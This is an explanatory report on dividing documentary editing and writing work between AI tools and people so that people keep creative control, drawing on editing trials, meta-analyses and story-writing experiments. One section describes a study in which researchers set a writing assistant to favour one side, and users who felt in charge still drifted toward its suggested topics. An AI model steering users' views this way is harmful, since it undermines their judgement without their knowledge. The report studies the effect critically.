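# Dividing Creative Work Between AI and People So That People Keep Control

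## What creative control means and how work with AI is divided

Creative control is the power to decide a work's content and form, including the power to reject or undo a tool's suggestions. Film editors, writers and journalists have long shared their work with researchers, assistants and producers. They now also share it with AI systems, which can transcribe and search recordings, summarise documents, suggest what to include and produce whole drafts. Some of these tasks involve far more decisions about the story than others, so how a maker divides the work affects who controls the result.

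In this invented example, an editor has four weeks to make a 30-minute documentary about the last year of a village school from 40 hours of footage. The film will use one minute of every 80 minutes of footage. Watching all the footage once at normal speed would take a 40-hour working week, a quarter of the schedule, before the editor had compared any takes or joined any shots.

The usual proposal for such a project is that the AI handles retrieval while the editor keeps the narrative judgement. Retrieval means finding items in a body of material that match a request, such as clips, quotations or documents. Narrative judgement means deciding what matters, what to leave out, and what order and emphasis to give the rest. This division is meant to save time and reduce cognitive load, the demand a task places on limited attention and working memory. An editor who is trying to remember which tape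 held a remark about the school bus has less attention left for what the remark means. *A Systematic Review of Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singh, Hindriks and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 62 papers on systems that create alongside people, expresses the hope more generally, saying that AI can take on "routine or complex tasks" while people concentrate on higher-order creative thinking. Including complex tasks extends the proposal well beyond retrieval.

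One hazard is over-reliance, which means accepting AI output that the person would have changed or rejected after examining it properly. Engineers knew about this problem long before generative AI. *Humans and Automation*, a paper on how people use and misuse automated systems, classes over-reliance as misuse and links it to poor monitoring and biased decisions. If the school editor asks for the ten best clips about the closure and builds a sequence from them without watching what came before or after each one, the editor still has the right to decide but has barely used it.

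### Control, the feeling of control, and ownership

Researchers do not use "agency" and "control" uniformly. Zhang, Wang and Yi (2025), in *Exploring Collaboration Patterns and Strategies in Human-AI Co-creation*, use "agency" to mean the intention that starts an action and the experience of steering it towards a goal, and "control" to mean the concrete means of carrying out the intention. In their terms, wanting to end a film on a caretaker locking a gate belongs to agency, while the search box, the timeline and the undo key belong to control. Creative control, as this report uses the term, requires both, because a person who has an intention but no means of carrying it out cannot determine the result.

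Actual control depends on which options reached the person and what the person could refuse or reverse. Two systems described by Singh and colleagues show how much a design can determine in advance. Lode Encoder, a tool for making video-game levels, shows the designer several complete levels generated by an AI model and lets the designer paint sections of them into a final level. It offers no traditional editing tools, so the designer may make hundreds of choices, but only among things the AI has already made. With Cobbie, a robot that sketches on paper, the user decides when to hand over the pen and where the robot will draw.

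People can feel in control of their writing even when an AI is steering it considerably. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, asked people to write a short statement on whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that the researchers had set to favour one side. Suggestions appeared in the text after a pause of about two seconds. In 19 interviews, held straight after the task over a replay of the session, participants expressed strong confidence that they were in charge because they could reject or change anything. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The researchers also analysed 1,291 logged sessions from an earlier experiment, 462 of them without AI, and found that essays written with the assistant leaned towards the topics it suggested. Writers could refuse any suggestion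 but couldn't choose which ideas the assistant offered.

These were brief opinion pieces, and the assistant ran on a GPT-3-based model with a deliberate slant, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how much an assistant would influence a month of film editing. But the mechanism applies to any tool that returns a list, because users can reject what is on the list but get no chance to consider what it leaves out.

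People who feel more in control can also have more actual control. In *Authorship Drift*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) had 302 people write an argumentative essay with a chatbot. They measured authorship by how participants used the AI's output and by participants' own ratings of ownership and control. Participants whose confidence that they could do the task alone stayed stable scored higher on both measures.

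Psychological ownership, a maker's feeling that the work is their own, is a separate concept. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), a paper on the design of AI writing tools, treats control as one source of this feeling, since people tend to feel that an outcome is theirs when they shaped it on purpose. Much smaller acts may be enough. *Where Do I 'Add the Egg'?* (2025), a study of co-writing systems, takes its title from a remark about baking that nobody had to add the egg, but adding it gave people the sense of a homemade touch.

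People can also feel in control of a process without feeling that they own its product. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) tested a tool that asks clarifying questions and shows its assumptions before it generates an image, story or video. Participants rated its effect from 1 (diminished) to 5 (augmented), with 3 for no change. Average ratings were 4.09 for sense of agency and 3.89 for control, but 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship (willingness to claim public credit). One participant felt no ownership of the product because the tool had offered options to choose between at every step, while another still felt like the author. The study had only eight participants, all from the researchers' own institution, and no comparison group, so the averages are weak evidence. The participants' accounts are more useful because they show that a single question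 about "control" would miss whether people felt the work was theirs. If the school editor says that the film feels like their own, that is good evidence that they feel ownership, but weak evidence of who chose the clips.

### Four functions open to automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work more finely than "the machine finds, the person decides". It separates four functions that a system can perform: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a system can be highly automated in one function and much less so in another. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At higher levels it narrows the options to a few, then recommends one, and at the highest it decides and acts without consulting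 anybody.

Parasuraman and colleagues did not write for film editors, so placing editing tasks on their model takes some interpretation:

| Task | Main function | Where it spills over |
|---|---|---|
| Logging (transcribing speech, labelling shots) | Acquiring information | Into analysis, when a label interprets: "conflict" instead of "two people in a corridor" |
| Searching | Acquiring information | Into analysis, when the tool ranks clips by how well they fit the request |
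| Summarising | Analysing information | Into decision, because a summary leaves things out |
| Ordering clips | Selecting a decision | Into analysis, when the order implies that one event caused another |
| Cutting | Carrying out a decision | Back into decision, when the tool also picks the moment to cut |

For the school film, one sensible setting would be high automation for transcription and search, with the AI producing a ranked list of clips from all 40 hours. Automation would stay low for ordering. The AI might propose two or three openings, but the editor would assemble the rough cut, the first assembly of selected clips in order, before fine adjustment. Automation could be high again for cutting, provided the tool makes only the trims that the editor specifies. Delegating execution gives up little control in digital editing because the editor can see a bad trim and undo it, but the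 editor can't correct a search that misses a clip in the same way, because there is no visible edit to undo.

The model also includes a warning relevant to the usual proposal, which is that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An editor who receives footage already logged does a different job from one who logged it, and knows the material differently.

Researchers disagree about how well the model predicts behaviour. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, accept a critic's point that models of this kind may fail to describe what operators do in complex systems, and that predictions differ from real-life observations. The four functions are safer to use as a vocabulary for describing a workflow than for predicting how well it will go.

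They also leave out who takes the initiative. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 134 papers on human-AI co-creation, published at leading human-computer interaction conferences over the 20 years up to August 2024. They sorted the 106 that described a system in enough detail by how much initiative the AI took. In 18 the AI was passive, acting only when the user called on it, and in 34 it reacted to what the user did. In another 12 it started actions under set conditions, in 9 it started them independently, and in the remaining 33 it worked as the user's partner. The categories are loose, since the review later describes passive AI as a subtle influence on how people work together, so the counts are rough at best. They still show that designers had moved well beyond tools that wait for a command.

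The same review describes the division of authority along three dimensions: who holds it, whether it is fixed or shifts during the work, and how detailed the decisions are. As an example of the third, an editor may approve a theme ("the children barely notice the closure") and leave every choice of shot to the AI, or choose each shot within a structure that the AI proposed. Both arrangements share authority, but they would produce different films. The review also lists ways for users to intervene besides accepting or rejecting suggestions: editing the output directly, changing the instructions or settings, and stepping in while the AI is still working.

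### Reasons for keeping a person in charge

People give several reasons for keeping humans in control and often don't distinguish between them. Only one of those reasons would disappear if AI became better than people at the task.

The argument from quality is that the editor may make a better film because the editor was in the room and knows that the caretaker's joke in hour 31 was aimed at somebody off camera. This argument applies to particular tasks at a particular time and could stop being true. It already looks doubtful for short fiction, where *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that readers rated all-AI stories as more creative than all-human ones, although the AI stories varied less.

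Homogenisation is the tendency of works made with the same AI to resemble one another. It reduces variety across the whole group of works, so it can do harm even when every single work improves. If 50 editors made films about 50 closing schools with the same assistant, each film might be better than its editor could have made alone, but by the fifth a viewer might still feel they had seen them all. This reason for people to keep control would be weaker if AI systems were more varied, but would not necessarily be weaker if they were only better.

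Accountability concerns who answers for the work. If a cut makes a parent appear to welcome the closure, the parent will complain to the editor or the broadcaster. Research on piloting and similar tasks has dealt with this problem for decades. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) warns against turning people from active controllers into passive monitors, especially when society still holds them responsible for the outcome. More accurate AI would make fewer mistakes, but someone would still have to answer for those that remained. Editors also need to do more than sign off on the work, because they can hardly defend a choice they never examined.

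Lastly, people value making things themselves. Li and colleagues point out that writing is a form of self-expression and social communication, and that however capable AI becomes, people may still want to influence what they write, own it and take part in the process. *Fabula* (2026), a large study of an AI storytelling tool developed with writers, confirmed earlier findings that writers want creative control. Singh and colleagues report that users are more satisfied and feel a stronger sense of ownership when a system gives them a lot of control. An editor who has followed the school for a year may want to find the ending by watching the footage, even if a tool could find a better one faster.

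These reasons lead to different divisions of labour. If only quality matters, the editor should hand over whatever the AI does best. An editor who cares about the process of making the film might keep the tedious work of logging, because the film starts to take shape in their mind as they do it.

### Three positions on where to divide the work

Supporters of a split at retrieval would let the AI transcribe, log and search, and would leave selection and order to the person. This boundary is easy to state, and it saves the most time when there is a lot of material. It also resembles the established practice of having an assistant prepare footage for an editor. An editor can easily reject search results, and without them, memory and fatigue would limit what the editor considers. Zhang and colleagues make a similar assumption about retrieval, excluding "simple data retrieval" from their review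 as routine automation without creative contribution.

Critics of the split dispute that assumption. A search has to treat some things as relevant and others as not. *Before the First Cut*, by anlen and Cizek, argues that AI logging and search in documentary editing therefore settle what is "findable" before the editor has watched anything. On this view, the person who keeps narrative judgement is choosing from material that has already been narrowed, much as the essay writers were in the study by Bhat and colleagues. Critics can still use the tools, and anlen and Cizek want filmmakers to be able to switch between machine-assisted and unfiltered views of their material. Their argument would also apply to a human assistant's log, though an editor can ask an assistant what they skipped and why. The disagreement is then about how much the filter changes the film and whether the editor can see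 it working.

A third group holds that if AI can do most of the work well, people should step in only where they add something. The useful question is then the one Li and colleagues ask, whether one person joining a writing process otherwise run by AI should plan, write, review or revise. This position has grown stronger as the systems have improved. Its supporters can also argue that people have more control when they make a few decisions with full attention than when they nominally supervise everything. By contrast, Lee and Seppelt, in *Human Factors in Automation Design*, hold that people's role becomes more important as automation grows more powerful, partly because automation changes the feedback that operators receive. A documentary editor who arrives for one decision in week three may not know the footage well enough to make it. Lee and Seppelt are writing about systems whose failures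 can be catastrophic, and a documentary's seldom are, but deciding without having followed the work is a problem in both cases.

Under the third position, the division of work depends on what counts as adding something. If only quality counts, the AI could assemble the whole school film and the editor could fix its weak points. If accountability also counts, the editor would at least have to watch each quotation in its original context before release. If the act of making the film counts, the editor might reasonably keep tasks that the AI does better.

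## Choosing which tasks to give to the AI

A common rule in newsrooms is to give the AI the routine work and keep the demanding work for people. IBC's *Behind the Agenda* (2025), an article from the organisers of a broadcasting trade show, calls this the "grunt work" assumption and compares it with two trials by public broadcasters, in which the task that looked routine went badly and the one that looked difficult went fairly well.

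### Two trials by public broadcasters

From February to November 2024, SWR, the public broadcaster for south-western Germany, tried to automate the cutting of local news clips. The clips run 20 to 60 seconds and show pictures over a spoken narration. SWR and the company Television.AI built the system into Adobe Premiere Pro, a standard editing program. AI models detected faces, types of shot and scene boundaries, and matched the pictures to the words. The team also wrote in editorial rules: no abrupt cuts, no mismatch between narration and pictures, and shots of four to five seconds.

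According to IBC, editors consistently found the results did not fit newsroom practice. Pictures did not match the narration or jumped awkwardly between scenes, and editors had to rework the clips extensively. Cutting by hand was often twice as fast as cutting with the AI.

The other trial concerned Neo, a news chatbot that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, developed with Swedish Radio. Neo retrieves news stories relevant to a question, then writes an answer from them and links to the originals (EBU, 2025). When IBC wrote about it, Neo drew on more than 3.5 million articles from public broadcasters, with about 3,000 more added each day. IBC reports that refinements raised the accuracy of Neo's answers from 20% to 78%, and that it received nearly 10,000 queries in its first month at Swedish Radio.

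These results are hard to compare. SWR compared its system with professionals doing the same job, whereas the figures for Neo compare it with an earlier version of itself. No journalist answered the same questions as Neo, and at 78%, more than one in five of its answers still fell short. SWR's editors might have called their trial a failure even if they had found 78% of the clips usable. The trials are therefore weak evidence that AI answers news questions better than it cuts clips. They suggest more strongly that people misjudge which work is routine, because cutting a 30-second clip seems mechanical mainly to people who have never done it.

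Neo also had unusually good material to search. Journalists had written, dated and published every article in its collection, while nobody has described most of the 40 hours of school footage. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) used BBC stories partly because search engines index them well, and it warns that retrieval would plausibly be worse with sources that are indexed less well. The school editor shouldn't expect a search of raw footage to be as accurate as Neo's search.

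### Explicit rules and tacit judgement

IBC explains the two results by distinguishing explicit from tacit knowledge. People can write down and check explicit knowledge, such as the date of an article or the source of a quotation. Tacit knowledge is what the philosopher Michael Polanyi meant by "we know more than we can tell". An editor may know how long to hold on a politician's pause without being able to give a rule for it. IBC proposes delegating tasks that people can reduce to explicit rules and checkable results, even when the stakes are high, and keeping tasks that depend on tacit judgement, even when they look dull.

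Sports editing supports this proposal. Automated highlights are common in sport because software can detect explicit cues, such as a whistle or a goal, and cut the footage accordingly. Neo's developers also made their task more explicit by restricting the chatbot to accredited reporting, requiring citations and using dates to favour recent stories.

The explanation fits the SWR trial less well. SWR did have written rules, and one prohibited the mismatches that editors complained about. But a written rule only helps if the system can recognise when a clip breaks it. Software can keep shots to four or five seconds by counting frames, but following "no mismatch between narration and pictures" requires judging what matches. If the narrator says that parents fear for the village, an empty playground might be the right picture or a cliché.

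A more serious objection is that AI may learn tacit conventions from examples. Polanyi's remark concerns what people can put into words, but nobody has to state the conventions for a model trained on thousands of finished clips. Language models already write idiomatic sentences without being given rules for idiom. SWR tested 2024 technology, and IBC says only that AI "currently" fails at such tasks.

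Some recent evidence supports the objection. Kühnl (2026), a German journalist with 30 years in television, described an AI edit suite he built. He puts in raw footage and notes, and it produces a report that he considers ready for broadcast, narrated by a clone of his voice. He can intervene at every step, but for his demonstration he let it run without stopping on footage about assistance dogs in Mannheim. It made a two-and-a-half-minute report and a short video for social media. However, Kühnl was judging his own system, and he didn't compare it with another editor. He also says he combined what he had learned about AI with his television experience, so the system may work partly because an experienced journalist turned his own habits into instructions.

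Audiences may care less about these conventions than editors do. In a German survey of 143 people, reported in *Evaluating AI Editing Algorithms for Video News Reporting*, participants mostly couldn't tell which news clips an AI had edited. LMU's *Automated news video production is better with a human touch* (2024), a university summary of another study, reports that audiences received automated news videos as well as manually made ones only when people had edited the automated videos. A newsroom that publishes dozens of clips a day could reasonably decide not to spend an editor's time on a flaw few viewers notice. A documentary maker has less reason to make that choice, because the editor's taste is part of what the film offers.

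If models keep learning tacit conventions, people will be able to rule out fewer and fewer tasks by asking whether they can write down the rule. Asking whether someone can easily check the result will remain useful for longer. A reader can open the article behind one of Neo's answers and see whether it supports the answer, but can't tell from the link whether Neo failed to retrieve a better article. Similarly, the school editor can confirm in seconds that a clip shows the caretaker, but would have to watch all the footage of him to confirm that the clip shows his most revealing moment.

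### What German broadcasters have delegated since

IBC reports that SWR's team still saw significant potential in automatic cutting and that work on it continues across ARD, the network of German regional public broadcasters to which SWR belongs. WDR, another member, had its own version, which van de Sand, Tarut and Schoog-Döhring presented to an EBU seminar in January 2025 (*AutoCut*, 2025). Lamm presented SWR's work to the EBU two months later (*Auto-Cut*, 2025). That same month, the EBU's technology magazine, *tech-i* (2025), described SWR as moving towards "agentic" tools, which perform actions as well as giving answers.

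ARD has also given AI some narrower jobs. Pluta reports in *ARD* that the broadcaster assigned traffic and weather reports in two joint radio programmes to AI voices but left acute danger alerts to the live editorial team. Traffic reports and danger alerts are about equally easy to put into rules, so ARD must have divided them this way because a mistake in an alert could do more harm. *Recherchiert von uns. Zusammengefasst von KI* (2026), published by ARD's Bavarian member, BR, describes a news assistant that BR launched in October 2026. Its design resembles Neo's, and it uses only journalistically checked reporting from two of ARD's news services.

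Nünning (2026) reports in *Human out of the Loop* that Radio Bremen goes further and leaves the subtitling of its regional magazine entirely to AI, although its own guidelines make editors responsible for checking and approving AI-generated content. Subtitling should suit IBC's test well, since anyone can compare the subtitles with the soundtrack. But choosing a task that can be checked only helps if someone checks it, and a broadcaster that delegates to save labour also has a reason to cut back on checking.

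### Evidence on combining people and AI

Anyone who divides work between a person and an AI assumes that the two will do better together than either would alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) tested that assumption in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, a meta-analysis statistically pooling 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment had measured people alone, AI alone and the two combined.

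The researchers expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. Combinations did better than people alone, with an average *g* of 0.64. Against whichever of the two was better alone, they did worse:

| Combination compared with the better of person or AI alone | Average *g* | 95% confidence interval |
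|---|---|---|
| All experiments | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Decision tasks (choosing from a set of options) | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks (producing open-ended content) | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Tasks where people did better alone | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Tasks where AI did better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, because its confidence interval includes zero, but the difference between creation and decision tasks was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work involves a lot of routine filling in of details, which AI can do while people supply the idea.

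Two of the experiments they discuss illustrate the last two rows. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but people using the AI were right only 69% of the time. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. The researchers think the results differ because people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the AI.

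Picking clips from an AI's shortlist looks more like a decision task, and drafting narration looks more like a creation task, so the school editor might gain more from AI help with wording than with selection. The comparison is loose, though, because a hotel review is either fake or genuine, while an editor's choice to open with the caretaker instead of the head teacher has no correct answer to score it against.

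All these experiments predate current models. In them, adding a person lowered the measured result on tasks where the AI outperformed people working alone, and there will be more such tasks as AI improves. If measured quality is all that matters, this favours the view that people should step in only where they add something.

The meta-analysis is less informative about assigning different parts of a job in advance. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision on the whole task after receiving the AI's input. Only three experiments assigned separate subtasks to people and AI beforehand. Their average *g* was 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so the effect could be a sizeable loss or a large gain. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro says that people excel at subtasks involving context and emotional intelligence, and AI at repetitive, high-volume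 or data-driven ones. That may be right, but three experiments are weak evidence for it. In the same article, Malone advises redesigning the whole process instead of just dividing up its parts. For instance, if finding a shot took one minute, an editor could try five openings in the time that two used to take.

### How editors and animators divide the work

For *Automation and creativity in AI-driven film editing*, Caballero and Sora-Domenjó (2024) interviewed 15 film editors in Spain, who had each edited at least two feature films. These editors would divide the work differently from the usual proposal. They were open to automated help with organising material, and several wanted to automate "deliverables", the versions of a finished film that different platforms and formats require. But they thought it was very important to watch the footage themselves, repeatedly.

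One reason was that editors sometimes find useful footage by chance. One editor described looking for a shot of a palm tree and finding the car needed for sequence 32. Another thought heavily tagged footage could be dangerous because an editor would find only what the tags described. None of the 15 had used automated labelling, so they were describing what they expected, and some feared for their jobs. Still, more accurate tags would not preserve chance finds, because a search that returns only the palm tree won't turn up the car.

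Some makers of animation and television drama in Japan delegate much more of the picture-making to AI. AdverTimes' *何をAIに任せ、何を手元に残すか* (2026), a column by the technical director Taichi Okada, describes an animator who leaves in-betweening, the drawing of frames that connect one key drawing to the next, to AI. The animator keeps the key drawings, the division into shots and the direction, and words the prompts so that the AI doesn't add any direction.

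Okada also describes a TV Asahi drama that began in October 2026 and uses AI-generated material in more than 1,000 shots. Its producer says AI made hardly any of these shots entirely. For a village scene, the team models the layout in 3D and generates a background for each camera angle. A background director checks that the backgrounds match the real location before the team generates video and combines it with live action. Okada concludes that makers still decide what to show and how, and use AI to carry out those decisions. He bases this on a handful of cases and notes that the animators he cites don't represent commercial studios.

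In the Japanese examples, the animator has key drawings and the drama team has a village layout before the AI starts. The school film has nothing similar. Caballero and Sora-Domenjó found that documentary editors often have no script and discover the story while viewing the footage. An editor can't have an AI just carry out an idea that doesn't exist yet, so watching the footage is part of deciding the story, even though it looks like preparation.

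### The labour objection

Separating the idea from its execution can also change who is in charge. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), Harry Braverman argued that when managers split work this way, control passes from workers to management. In *Production Line TV* (2026), Zoellner and Dixon examined whether this had happened in British factual television. In 2022 and 2023 they interviewed 12 experienced freelancers: seven producer-directors, who film on location, and five edit producers, who turn the footage into a programme.

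One producer-director used to lead a programme through filming, scripting and editing. Now separate teams often film and edit at the same time, and only management sees the whole. Interviewees said that executives stuck to stories they had chosen before filming, and that edit producers had to make the footage fit. One edit producer said that many producer-directors no longer knew how to film a sequence that would cut together, because they had never sat through an edit.

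Another, asked only to imagine less time spent logging footage, predicted that companies would "just use it to cut down the overall production time". This is the strongest part of the objection for anyone delegating retrieval, because the case for delegating it usually assumes that the editor will get to use the saved time to think.

The interviewees were discussing reorganised production, not AI, and people with 20 to 30 years in the business may remember the old system fondly. AI could also bring production closer to the old system than to the new one. Kühnl's edit suite, for example, lets one journalist control a report from raw footage to narration. The outcome depends largely on who sets the schedule. If AI saves the school editor a week and the producer then cuts the schedule from four weeks to three, the editor has no more time for narrative judgement than before. It would be sensible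 to agree before the project starts on how to use the saved time.

### A break-even test

Editors can estimate whether there will be any saved time. Delegation is faster when:

briefing time + checking time + (chance of repair × repair time) < time to do the task by hand

The figures in these examples are invented. Suppose an editor takes 20 minutes to find a particular shot by hand. Describing it to the AI takes one minute, and looking through the results takes three. One search in five fails, and the editor then has to find the shot by hand. The expected time with the AI is 1 + 3 + 0.2 × 20 = 8 minutes, so delegating the search saves 12 minutes on average.

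Suppose cutting a news clip by hand takes 30 minutes. Briefing the AI takes five minutes, checking its work takes ten, and 80% of the clips need 30 minutes of repair. The expected time per clip is 5 + 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 39 minutes, nine more than by hand. Reusing one brief for ten clips would reduce briefing to half a minute per clip, but each clip would still take an average of 34.5 minutes.

The same formula gives the failure rate below which delegating a task saves time. With these figures, delegating searches saves time if fewer than 80% of them fail, and delegating cuts saves time if fewer than 50% of clips need repair. If a better model lowered the repair rate to 30%, the expected time for a clip would be 24 minutes and delegation would be worthwhile. An editor can estimate the repair rate by trying the tool on ten typical cases, and should repeat the test when the tool changes.

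The formula also gives an idea of how badly the SWR trial went. If a clip took 30 minutes by hand, a workflow that took twice as long would need 60. The invented briefing and checking times add up to 15 minutes, so even if every clip needed 30 minutes of repair, the total would be only 45. To reach 60, repair would have to take 45 minutes, which is longer than making the clip again by hand. That can happen when an editor has to work out why a cut is wrong before undoing it.

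The calculation leaves out errors that nobody notices. An editor who stops checking search results also stops finding failures, so the expected time falls from eight minutes to one, and the most careless way of working scores best. Skipping checks is tempting because checking is tiring, but a misleading quotation that reaches the screen may do harm that far outweighs the minutes saved.

Even a correct time estimate isn't enough to determine who should make a decision. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ordering the school film by hand takes 40 hours. An AI could do it after ten minutes of briefing, and the editor could watch the result in 30 minutes, with a 50% chance of having to start over by hand. The expected time would be 20 hours and 40 minutes, a saving of more than 19 hours. But the editor would have delegated the decision that determines what the film says. The calculation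 counts the 40 hours only as time that could be saved, although the editor may need them to work out what the film is about. The estimate also depends on the editor being able to recognise an order that needs repair without having tried any others.

### A task table for the documentary

For the school film, the editor can keep all tasks that determine the film's message, however much time delegation would save. The AI can do the remaining tasks where checking its work is practical and using it is expected to save time. Under this rule, the editor watches all 40 hours of footage, even though this takes one week in four, because the Spanish editors' argument about chance finds is strongest for a film without a script.

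| Task | Who does it | How the editor keeps control |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing interviews | AI | Listen to the recording of every line used in the film |
| Labelling people, places and dates | AI | Check a sample, and leave out interpretive labels such as "conflict" |
| Watching the footage | Editor | Take notes independently of the AI's labels |
| Finding a shot the editor remembers | AI | Confirm by sight that it is the right shot |
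| Finding everything said about the closure | AI and editor | Compare the results with the viewing notes, since missing clips leave no trace |
| Choosing the people and moments that matter | Editor | Treat AI suggestions as additions to the editor's own choices |
| Deciding the order and the ending | Editor | Try alternatives before settling on one |
| Writing narration | Editor decides the points, AI may offer wording | Compare every factual statement with the footage or documents |
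| Trimming clips at points the editor has marked | AI | Watch each join and undo bad trims |
| Checking quotations in context | Editor | Watch what came before and after each one |
| Subtitling | AI | Read every subtitle against the soundtrack before release |
| Preparing versions for different platforms | AI | Check the technical requirements and watch each version |

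## Choosing the stage at which a person takes part

Dividing creative work with an AI also means deciding when the person should act. An editor could write an outline and have an AI build the film from it, or have the AI write the outline and build the film, then rework the result. These approaches may lead to different films. The most direct evidence on this comes from short stories.

### One person in an AI writing process

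Li and colleagues split the writing of a story into six steps: Plan, Write, and two rounds of Review and Revise. A different contributor took each step, working from a writing prompt and the material passed on from the previous step. Reviewers could only comment on the story, while revisers could rewrite it. People did every step in some chains, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo did every step in others. In four mixed versions, people did one kind of step and the AI did the rest.

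The chains involved 333 people and produced 427 stories, counting each draft and revision separately. Another 227 people rated the stories' overall creativity from 1 to 7, with four raters for each story. They knew that either a person or an AI might have written each story, but not which one had.

To measure diversity, the researchers used software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning, which let them calculate how similar two stories were. They compared each story with those that other chains of the same kind had produced from the same prompt:

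diversity = 1 − average similarity

Suppose a story has similarities of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 to three others. The average is 0.7, so its diversity is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. A story can score well by being inventive or by ignoring the prompt, as long as the other stories don't do the same.

All-AI chains scored 5.10 for creativity and 0.19 for diversity. All-human chains scored 4.35 and 0.53. The mixed chains ended up between these two in diversity:

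| Step done by people | People per chain | Diversity of the final story |
|---|---|---|
| Revise | 2 | 0.401 |
| Plan | 1 | 0.358 |
| Write | 1 | 0.278 |
| Review | 2 | 0.214 |

Stories were significantly more diverse than all-AI stories when people had planned, drafted or revised them, but not when people had only reviewed them. The gap between Revise and Plan could be due to chance. The paper's text once gives 0.401 as the figure for Review, but its other results show that the figure belongs to Revise.

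### Why a plan outlasts a draft

In the all-human chains, people often dropped characters, events and causal links or turned them into something else, while the AI in the all-AI chains mostly paraphrased them or added detail. Li and colleagues had another AI model, Grok 4.6, label what each contributor did to these elements.

In one human chain, the draft ended by implying that a character called Jackie falls from a cliff so that other versions of her can grow stronger. A later reviser removed that ending and had another character catch her. In an AI chain, a reviser changed "rendering her unseen" to "shielding her from the eyes", which left the traveller as invisible as before. Two AI chains produced the same plot, about a researcher who treats a conscious AI as compensation for the loss of his daughter.

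This difference helps explain the scores in the table. A plan consists mostly of characters and events, which the AI tends to keep, so a human plan largely survives two rounds of AI revision, whereas a human draft is more vulnerable. First drafts were about equally diverse whether a person had written the plan or the draft, but AI revision then lowered the diversity of the human drafts by 0.076 and that of the stories with human plans by only 0.04. Human drafters had also started from an AI's plan, which limited how far they strayed.

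Reviewers had the least effect because the AI revisers mostly ignored their comments. Yet people in all the roles rated their own creative contributions similarly. Like the essay writers in the study by Bhat and colleagues, the reviewers judged their own influence poorly.

Human revisers had two advantages, since they could change the story directly and no AI rewrote it after the second revision. The experiment had no chain in which an AI revised after the last human reviser, so it can't separate the benefit of revising from the benefit of going last.

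Some of the measured diversity is worth little. Measured diversity in the all-AI chains rose slightly during revision, although the plots hardly changed, because the measure also counts differences in wording. Some of the diversity among human writers came from going off topic. One prompt led to stories about an AI becoming conscious, but a human drafter wrote about a young man sleeping on a bench. The next reviser turned the scene into an AI's first experience of having a body, and the story's creativity rating rose from 3.75 to 5.75.

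### Weighing creativity against diversity

Which role is best depends on how much diversity matters compared with creativity. Li and colleagues expressed this as a utility, a single score that combines the two:

U = u × diversity + (1 − u) × creativity

The weight *u* runs from 0, where only creativity counts, to 1, where only diversity counts. The researchers first standardised both measures, subtracting the overall average and dividing by the typical spread, so that creativity ratings of around 5 would not outweigh diversity scores of less than 1. Review was best when *u* was below 0.199, Plan between 0.199 and 0.502, and Revise above 0.502, while Write was not best at any weight.

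A simpler version of the calculation gives the same ranking. The final creativity averages were 5.33 for Review and 4.54 for Revise. These averages, the diversity scores and the two switching points imply that Plan scored about 4.97 for creativity. They also imply that standardising makes 0.1 of diversity count as much as one point of creativity, so the formula can use diversity scores multiplied by 10. For Plan at *u* = 0.3, this gives 0.3 × 3.58 + 0.7 × 4.97 = 4.55.

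| Person's role | Diversity, in tenths | Creativity | U at u = 0.1 | U at u = 0.3 | U at u = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | 2.14 | 5.33 | 5.01 | 4.37 | 3.42 |
| Plan | 3.58 | 4.97 | 4.83 | 4.55 | 4.14 |
| Revise | 4.01 | 4.54 | 4.49 | 4.38 | 4.22 |
| Best role | | | Review | Plan | Revise |

How much diversity makes up for a given loss of creativity depends on how widely these particular stories varied, not on anyone's view of how much variety matters. Someone who sets *u* at 0.5 because they care equally about both may therefore not get the balance they want.

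It is also unclear who should choose *u*. A broadcaster commissioning 20 documentaries can see whether they resemble one another and may want a high weight on diversity, but an editor making one film has nothing to compare it with and may reasonably care only about its quality.

Li and colleagues also tried adding the contributors' enjoyment to the formula. People enjoyed writing more than reviewing, but including enjoyment only modestly affected which role was best. The writing role ranked first only when enjoyment was given nearly all the weight.

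### How reliable the ranking is

The two switching points are less precise than they look, because none of the differences in creativity between the four mixed versions was statistically significant. If those differences were due to chance, Revise, which had the highest average diversity, would come first at every weight above zero. If its small lead in diversity over Plan were also due to chance, the two would tie. Either way, planning and revising preserved more variety than reviewing did.

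Revise also had twice as much human work as Plan, since each chain had two revision steps and only one planning step. Some of its lead may come from having a second person.

The participants were crowd workers who had up to 20 minutes for each step, and their stories were only a few hundred words long. Li and colleagues acknowledge that in earlier research, expert writers' stories were more creative than AI stories. A professional editor's last pass might therefore improve a film, even though a crowd worker's revision seemed to make a story worse. The raters weren't experts either, but most audiences aren't experts.

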